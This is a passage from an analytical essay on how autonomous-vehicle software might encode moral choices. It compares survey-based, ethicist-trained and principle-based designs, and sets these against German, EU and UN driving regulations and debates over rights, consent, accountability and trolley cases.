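Constructivists hold the more demanding view that moral principles are the ones people would agree on under the right conditions. T. M. Scanlon, for example, asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject if everyone were looking for rules they could all accept. On this view, agreement is part of what makes a principle right, rather than just evidence that it is. One can then get from "is" to "ought", but only by starting from facts about informed people reasoning together, which 13 clicks on a website don't provide.

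LaCroix answers a simpler version of this defence, which holds that there are no moral facts and that public approval is therefore the closest thing to a measure of ethics. LaCroix replies that this is "true, but it is also beside the point", because most researchers present their scores as if they measured something more. That criticism of those researchers is fair, but it doesn't apply to a designer who says openly that approval is all there is. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the later argument by LaCroix and Luccioni that nobody could benchmark ethics without moral realism.

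The defences therefore require different data. Predicting public anger requires a representative sample of hasty opinions, since the anger may be hasty too. Cancelling out errors requires independent voters who are right more often than wrong, but they need not have thought for long. Appealing to society's considered view requires people who have thought the matter through, and constructivism also requires that they be impartial and have a chance to hear other people's reasons.

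By that standard, the largest data set is among the weakest. The TUM survey built in some impartiality, because participants did not know which of the two people they might be. The food charity's participants knew the work and studied models of their own answers, and at least one changed her mind about what should count. Neither project required people to justify their choices to someone who would be worse off because of them.

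### Learning from ethicists where they agree

In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) accept that a machine can learn ethics from examples but want the examples to come from ethicists. Their program, also called GenEth, learns only from cases where ethicists agree on the right action. Anderson and Anderson say a machine should not make decisions in cases where ethicists disagree.

One example is a car that can take control from its driver. An ethicist scores each option in small whole numbers for how far it satisfies or violates certain duties. Suppose the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. Taking control scores +1 for keeping to the speed limit, −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy and −1 for preventing harm to people. Leaving the driver alone scores the opposite on all three. The ethicist says the car should leave the driver alone, so the program subtracts the scores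 for taking control from the scores for leaving the driver alone and stores the differences: −2 for speed, +2 for autonomy and +2 for preventing harm.

The program then looks for the least restrictive rule that approves every stored case and rejects every case with the verdict reversed. It starts with a rule that approves everything and raises the minimum differences step by step until the rule rejects every reversed verdict. If the rule then also rejects some correct verdicts, the program adds another clause to approve them. From six driving cases it produced a rule with five clauses, and an action needs to satisfy only one of them. Under one clause, an action is better if it does more to keep the car within the speed limit and is at most one point worse at preventing harm. The car can therefore take control from an ordinary speeder, but not from the driver on the way to hospital, because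 taking control in that case is two points worse at preventing harm.

This has two advantages over a weighted sum. A reader can trace each clause back to the cases that produced it and use them to explain the car's actions. The program also detects contradictions. If an ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with the same scores, GenEth prompts the ethicist for a feature that distinguishes them or for a finer scale, whereas a preference model would treat the conflict as random error.

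But six cases are very few, and the rule has a serious flaw. Under one clause, an action is better if it does more to keep the car in its lane, and under another, if it does more to prevent harm. Neither clause has any other condition. If a driver leaves the lane to avoid a child, steering back satisfies the lane clause and leaving the driver alone satisfies the harm clause, so the rule ranks each action above the other. None of the six cases involves a conflict between lane-keeping and someone's safety. One more case would fix this, and Anderson and Anderson expect further cases to refine the rule, but someone has to identify the right ones.

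In a test of GenEth, five ethicists answered 28 questions about driving, medicine, and search and rescue, and 123 of their 140 answers, or 88 percent, matched the program's. About 60 percent of the questions repeated cases the program had learned from. One of the ethicists worked on the project and gave the program's answer every time. Without that person, the figure is 85 percent. Most of the ethicists agreed with the program's answer on every question, which is decent evidence that they share a view of such cases. But this test, like those of the voting system and the Bayesian model, measures agreement with people.

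The reason for trusting these people determines whether it matters that they are ethicists. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker consider two possible reasons. The first is that ethicists' intuitions may tend to match the correct principles. We could check this only if we already knew the principles, in which case we would not need the intuitions. Research has also found that professional ethicists' intuitions differ little from other people's. The second is that careful people might perceive moral truths directly, as the philosopher W. D. Ross thought, somewhat as they see that a contradiction must be false. This would avoid Hume's problem, but few philosophers now accept it, and it does not help when careful people perceive different things.

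Anderson and Anderson propose keeping machines out of cases where people disagree about what is ethical. They expect this to leave plenty for machines to do, because they think people disagree less about how a machine should treat a person than about how two people should treat each other. This approach works for a medication reminder, but not for a car whose brakes have failed, because the car is already in a disputed case.

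Six years later, both Andersons co-wrote *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020), which turns to the public in such cases. The paper starts with the German ethics commission, which firmly banned distinctions by age or sex but was vague on harder questions. The commission forbade setting one victim off against another, then said in the next sentence that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The paper treats this vagueness as understandable, because a few experts are reluctant to take responsibility for choosing an option when all are defensible and none is ideal.

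In their framework, experts therefore decide whether the questions may weigh a contested factor, such as sex, against another. Members of the public then judge the dilemmas, and a method like GenEth's turns their answers into rules that a person can read. They applied it to 16 Moral Machine dilemmas with about 15,500 responses from roughly 1,200 people.

Unlike the voting system, this would let experts remove a prejudice before anyone votes on it. But the learning method accepts only one verdict per case. GenEth's ethicists could resolve a contradiction by talking until they found the missing feature. 1,200 strangers cannot do that, so a designer has to reduce a divided vote to a single answer before entering it into the program. A narrow majority then counts the same as a large one, as in the kidney program.

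### Using surveys to find facts

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker use opinion data differently. They start with ethical principles that they think follow from consistent reasoning. Each principle states a condition that an action must meet, and the designer uses observation to check whether the action meets it.

Under one principle, an agent should choose, among the actions that the other principles allow, one that it can reasonably expect to produce the most total welfare. Suppose a car has to join a busy road from a side street. In some countries drivers push straight into the traffic, and the others expect this and make room. Elsewhere people consider it wrong and nobody expects it, so it could cause a crash. A designer can therefore learn how dangerous the manoeuvre is by surveying local drivers about what they find acceptable. Public opinion then helps to determine what the car should do because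 it is evidence of how people will react, and a designer can use it this way even if the public's moral views are mistaken.

Another principle forbids actions that the agent must believe are incompatible with other people's legitimate plans, unless those people have consented to the risk. Suppose a pedestrian runs in front of a car with another vehicle close behind it. Failing to brake is certain to kill or badly injure the pedestrian, which is incompatible with almost any plan the pedestrian has. Braking might cause a rear-end collision, but that isn't certain, so the car should brake. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker see little point in asking the public whether it should.

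Most people would probably agree with that verdict, but the reasoning behind it leaves out how likely the rear-end collision is. The reasoning would be the same whether the chance were 1 percent or 99 percent, because in either case the driver behind might escape unhurt. The TUM planner would treat those two situations very differently. If both collisions were certain, as in a Moral Machine dilemma, the principle would seem to forbid both braking and not braking.

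## Moral considerations the designs leave out

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker's principle about other people's plans limits what a car may do to one person to benefit others. Most of the seven designs set no such limit. European lawmakers have begun to set limits of this kind, and their rules provide a convenient way to identify what the designs leave out.

### What governments and their advisers have asked for

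Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) drew up 20 rules. The ninth bans distinguishing between people by personal features and offsetting victims against one another. Under the same rule, people who create traffic risks "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

The German parliament turned only part of this into law in 2021. Under the central provision, quoted in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023), a car's accident-avoidance system must put human life first, and if it cannot avoid harming someone, it must not apply "further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". The law neither bans offsetting victims against one another nor requires a car to save the larger number. Kirchmair considers this a serious gap, arguing that companies should not make life-and-death decisions themselves.

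The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to manufacturers that want EU approval for a fully automated vehicle. It bans "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". The car must not prioritise the lives of people inside it over those of people outside, and it should take account of how vulnerable each road user is. In 2020, an EU expert group made 20 non-binding recommendations, which include the advice on sharing risk that the TUM planner follows.

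A car that ran the voting system could not meet the EU rule, because the system distinguishes victims by age, sex, fitness and social status. Without those distinctions, the system could compare options only by how many people and animals would die, whether they are passengers, and whether they are crossing legally. The TUM planner and EthicAR come closer to meeting the rule, although EthicAR's injury formula accounts less fully for the vulnerability of people outside vehicles.

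In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems drive at least as well as a competent human, and must keep monitoring them on the road. They do this mainly through a safety case, a documented set of claims, arguments and evidence that an authority reviews (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). One of the two versions, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months.

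Britain is preparing safety principles based on a similar standard. The draft contains ten, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. BIBA (2026), an association of insurance brokers, says they cover vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, interaction with other road users, and road conditions. The government plans to put a final version before Parliament in 2027.

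The UN standard of a careful and competent driver settles little about dilemmas, because a person can meet it without having any view on whom to hit when every option harms someone. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal that each manufacturer should explain how it applies the standard, with no single approach presumed better. Manufacturers would then be the first to answer the moral questions, and regulators would have to judge their answers.

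### A right is more than a large weight

Suppose a designer wants a car never to trade a pedestrian's life for convenience. The designer sets a penalty of 1,000,000 for a death and 1 for each second of delay. If no delay exceeds an hour, a certain death always carries a larger penalty than any delay, so the penalty works like an absolute ban. But the car has to deal with probabilities. A one-in-100,000 chance of killing the pedestrian carries an expected penalty of only 10, so the car will accept it to save 11 seconds. With a larger penalty for death, the car would accept less risk to save the same time, but it would still accept some.

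Many people think that no amount of benefit can justify violating a right. The voting system and the Bayesian model cannot represent this, because they add all considerations together. The TUM planner partly can, because it sets a maximum acceptable risk. But that limit applies to each manoeuvre separately and doesn't restrict how often the car may approach it. If every pass of a cyclist carried a one-in-100,000 chance of a collision, a fleet that made 100,000 passes a day would hit about one cyclist a day.

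Rights may also forbid sacrificing one person to save several. The German commission cites a 2006 judgment about hijacked planes, in which the constitutional court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would treat them as mere instruments. A planner that only minimised total risk would sacrifice a person whenever doing so lowered the total.

All driving puts someone at some risk. A right never to be endangered would rule out even ambulances, so people who believe in such rights have to say how much risk violates one. They would struggle to do that without considering what the risk is for, which brings back some of the weighing they wanted to avoid. This difficulty does not show that saving time could ever justify running someone over on purpose.

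### Steering towards someone who was safe

A car's brakes fail as it approaches five people in the road. It can miss them only by swerving onto the pavement, where it would kill one person. Philippa Foot thought that our duty not to harm people is stronger than our duty to help them, which might count against swerving.

Agrawal and colleagues' better formulas include a penalty for swerving. The voting system has no feature for swerving, so its averaged model cannot reflect even visitors' weak preference for staying on course. The TUM planner's cost function has no term for swerving either.

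Designers have a good reason not to penalise swerving as such. As Kirchmair explains, Foot's runaway tram has a driver, who will kill somebody on either track. Two duties not to kill conflict, so the driver may steer towards the smaller group. Judith Jarvis Thomson put a bystander at the switch, who will kill nobody unless they interfere. An autonomous vehicle is more like the driver, because its planner selects a path many times a second, and going straight ahead is one of the options.

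This does not answer the objection of the person on the pavement, who was in no danger until the car turned. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving treats that person differently from people whom the car already threatens. It suggests that killing as few people as possible may be reasonable when several lives are already in danger, though its members could not agree on this. A designer could add a feature for whether someone was already in the car's path, but would have to decide when to check, because a person who is out of the path when the brakes fail may have been in it a second earlier.

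Lawyers discussed such cases long before software existed. In 1915 Josef Kohler imagined a driver who cannot stop and has people ahead, to the left and to the right. He asked whether a court should punish the driver for steering into one of them, and answered "certainly not". Kirchmair warns against treating that answer as advice to programmers. A court judges afterwards what one person did in an emergency, while a programmer decides in advance for every car.

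### Who caused the danger

The voting system and the TUM planner both give some weight to whether people obey traffic rules, but neither can record that a car's brakes failed because a robotaxi company skipped an inspection.

The commission's rule about uninvolved people partly covers this, because it gives special protection to those who did nothing to create the risk. A pedestrian on the pavement clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether the rule protects a cyclist in the traffic lane, or a passenger who pressed a button and has no influence on the driving. Kirchmair notes that the commission's members could not agree on a consistent justification for the rule as a whole.

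Judging fault also requires evidence, and a car has only a camera image and a fraction of a second, whereas a court may take months to establish why a pedestrian ran into the road. This is a strong argument for leaving most questions of fault to the courts afterwards. A company that knows about its own fault beforehand can act on it, for example by keeping a car with overdue brake maintenance in the depot, which is better than adding a feature to the crash formula.

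### Passengers and everybody else

A taxi driver owes passengers a safe journey, and a parent owes a child in the back seat more than that. The voting system has a feature for passengers, but its weight reflects visitors' preferences rather than any promise. The issue became public when a Mercedes representative said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. A German decree of 2022 then forbade manufacturers to rank other people's protection below that of occupants, a provision Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule". The EU regulation contains a similar rule.

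These rules seem right, because special duties have limits. A parent may rescue their own child from a river before a stranger's, but may not push the stranger's child in to make room on the bank. A car that steers into a cyclist to protect its passengers is closer to the parent who pushes the stranger's child in.

The rules do not give passengers lower priority, however, and the commission denies that anyone has a duty to die for others. It imagines a driver on a hillside road who comes upon children playing and could choose to go over the cliff to avoid risking their lives. In an automated car a programmer would make that choice, and the commission objects that even a correct decision would no longer be the driver's own. None of the seven designs includes a way for passengers to say whether they would accept such a sacrifice. A manufacturer could offer the option in a settings menu, but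 one passenger could not choose it for the others.

### People who never agreed to the risk

A robotaxi's passengers choose to ride in it, but the cyclists around it have not consented to the risk, and no company could ask every cyclist in a city. As a substitute for consent, the German commission suggests that programming to minimise the number of victims could be justified if it "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure", because it would then have been in everybody's interest before anyone knew who would be hurt. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which protects people in general although it harms a few.

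The condition is stricter than it looks. Here are invented numbers of deaths for the same distance driven.

| | Passengers | Cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Program A | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Program B | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Program C | 0 | 11 | 11 |

A designer who minimises total deaths would choose program B. Only A satisfies the commission's condition, although cyclists also have reason to prefer B to human drivers. Program C nearly halves total deaths but leaves cyclists worse off than they are now. The EU regulation defines unreasonable risk as an increase in the "overall level of risk" compared with a manually driven vehicle, so C would pass that test. It might still fail the separate rule about people outside the car.

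A more practical condition is that no group should be worse off than with human drivers. Waymo's injury figures suggest that its cars meet this condition for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, although the estimate for cyclists is uncertain.

Saying that people would agree is still different from asking them. Public bodies can, in a loose sense, consent on residents' behalf. Under the German law, a state authority must approve the area where a driverless vehicle operates, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021). Austin's school district tried to withhold consent by asking Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, but it could not require the company to do so.

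### Reasons for the person who was hit

If a car running the voting system swerved towards a cyclist and injured her, the explanation would be that it followed the average preferences of 1.3 million strangers. Lazar and Klein (2018), in *Why we need more than just data to create ethical driverless cars*, ask readers to imagine a human driver defending herself that way. They argue that surveys don't record the reasons for people's preferences, and that a society should handle moral disagreement through democratic participation, in which people debate and justify their choices to one another.

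Some designs make decisions easier to question. An engineer could show the cyclist how much each term in the TUM planner's cost function contributed, and could trace GenEth's clauses to the cases that produced them. End-to-end models are harder to question. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan told UN experts in October 2026 that such models may leave investigators unable to find the root cause of an accident. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) reports that the British government nonetheless did not think explainability needed its own safety principle.

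The EU regulation requires cars to record when an emergency manoeuvre starts, where it happens and which software version is running. These records can help to explain what caused a crash, such as the software misjudging the cyclist's speed. The cyclist may also want a justification that she can dispute, such as "We let our cars pass this close because a wider gap would force them into oncoming traffic."

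It would be unfair to demand that an autonomous vehicle account fully for every movement, since human drivers often cannot explain a sudden swerve either. But a manufacturer has years to prepare a defence of its general policy. The UN safety case requires something like this, though manufacturers address it to an authority and not to the people they endanger. The commission wanted guidance on programming to be public and open to independent review. Britain has gone a little further in its 2026 consultation paper, *Automated vehicles*, by inviting any member of the public to comment on its principles, regardless of technical expertise. Such a process gives people reasons and a chance to reply, although a majority can still outvote a minority such as cyclists.

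### Who answers for the decision

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving says accountability moves from the motorist to the manufacturers, the operators, and the public bodies that make decisions about roads and law. It compares automated driving to airbags. A death caused by an airbag is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it took every precaution one could reasonably expect.

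German law also requires a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off from outside. Naming one person could let others escape responsibility. In the Austin case, blaming only the remote worker who gave the wrong answer would excuse the people who decided that one mistaken answer could send a stopped car past a school bus.

The designs cannot settle who is liable for harm, and perhaps they don't need to, because a legislature can make a company liable whatever software it uses. The choice of design still affects whether blame is fair. An engineer who set a weight on cyclists' safety can reasonably be held responsible for it, but a website visitor who clicked on 13 pictures cannot be held responsible for what a car did based on the average of everybody's clicks.

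### Choices made before the emergency

Suppose a child steps into the road 12 metres ahead of a car. The car takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. Its braking distance is its speed squared divided by 14.

| Speed | Distance covered before braking | Braking distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 km/h (8 m/s) | 2.4 m | 4.6 m | Stops 5 metres short |
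| 40 km/h (11 m/s) | 3.3 m | 8.6 m | Stops just short |
| 47 km/h (13 m/s) | 3.9 m | 12.1 m | Hits the child at 27 km/h |

In this example, driving 7 km/h more slowly prevents the collision. Once the child has stepped out, no weight the software gives to children's lives could do as much. Under the commission's fifth rule, technology should prevent critical situations from arising, and the EU regulation requires anticipatory driving. The TUM planner can choose a lower speed, but its calculation covers only the next two seconds and the road users it has detected, so a child behind a parked van has no effect on it. Waymo's Critic could reward slowing down near schools if its designers included that.

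Route choice comes even earlier. A robotaxi that avoids the street outside a primary school at drop-off time will not meet a child there. The EU regulation excludes "trip scheduling and selection of destinations and waypoints" from its definition of the driving task, so its rules for that task do not cover route choice. The crash formulas do not cover it either. Companies do make such choices. Waymo, for example, restricted motorway driving after its cars had entered construction zones.

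Someone also decides which neighbourhoods get the service. Heather Roff warns in an essay for Brookings that automated deliveries may mostly help affluent people who live near shops, and do little for poor areas without a supermarket. Cities may also build overpasses or fences that keep pedestrians out of the cars' way. The food charity's program handles unequal access better than the driving systems do, because it scores poverty and travel time when it ranks recipients. A company can fairly reply that it has no duty to serve everyone at a loss. A city that wants wider coverage could pay for it or make it a condition of a permit.

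### Whether trolley cases are a distraction

Roff thinks these wider choices matter more than trolley cases, which she calls a red herring. A trolley case involves a single choice, but a car makes a long sequence of choices under uncertainty, each of which affects the next. Training the car on thousands of simulated dilemmas would not help, because someone has to specify the right answer before a program can learn it.

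Lazar and Klein show that treating outcomes as certain hides how much worse people consider one death than another. Suppose a car must choose between a 10 percent chance of killing a child and a 50 percent chance of killing a pensioner. If it minimises expected loss, it should endanger the pensioner only if the child's death counts as more than five times as bad. A survey can find that most people would save the child without revealing whether they think the child's death is five times as bad or only slightly worse.

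Roff reports that the philosopher Patrick Lin defends trolley cases because they isolate particular questions, such as whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. Lin adds that programmers, unlike drivers in an emergency, have time to get the answer right and so bear more responsibility for a bad one. Geoff Keeling also argues that trolley cases are relevant to automated vehicles, even though they simplify real collisions. Kirchmair notes that with millions of cars on the road, even extraordinary situations become likely somewhere.

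Roff is right about priorities, and the braking example supports her. But she goes too far when she suggests that anyone who believes in rights does not need trolley cases because killing is then impermissible regardless of the numbers. A car with failed brakes may kill someone whichever way it turns, and a ban on killing does not determine which way it should turn. The comparison between Foot's driver and Thomson's bystander helps with this question. Trolley cases are therefore useful for working out principles, but much less useful as training data or as a list of what matters in traffic.

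### What a longer list of features could repair

Some of these omissions are simple to repair, at least in principle. A designer can add features for whether someone was already in danger, whether they are outside a vehicle, and whether a route passes a school. A designer can also decide which animals count and write that into the software. In May 2026 the experts drafting the UN rules discussed a proposal to count animals as road users, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects.

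No list of features would fix some other omissions. The voting system's model compares two alternatives by β·(x − z), the weighted difference between their features, so a feature with the same value in both cannot affect the choice. Suppose two towns have identical cars, but the residents of one debated and approved the weights, while a company set them secretly in the other. The residents of the second town have a complaint that those of the first do not. A designer could add a feature called "residents agreed", with a value of 1 in the first town and 0 in the second. But within each town it would be the same for every path the car could take, so it would cancel out and the cars in both towns would still drive exactly alike.

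The same is true of whether anyone will explain a crash to the victim and who will be accountable for it. These depend on how people govern the car, not on where it steers. Consent is partly different, because one path may endanger a passenger who accepted the risk while another endangers a pedestrian who did not. A feature can record that difference, but not whether the public accepted the scheme as a whole.

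Rights fall between these groups. Whether a car violates a right depends on the path it takes, so software can take rights into account, but as a limit on its options rather than as another weight. Any consistent ranking of a finite set of options can be written as scores by giving the better options higher numbers, so scoring could reproduce the choices of a car that respects rights. But someone would have to judge which options violate a right before assigning the numbers, so the scores would only record that judgement.

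A company deciding whether to enter a town could score public consent, since entering and staying away differ in that respect. But in a weighted sum, enough revenue could outweigh the residents' refusal. If residents are entitled to refuse, their refusal has to settle the matter, and a law or a permit can make it binding.
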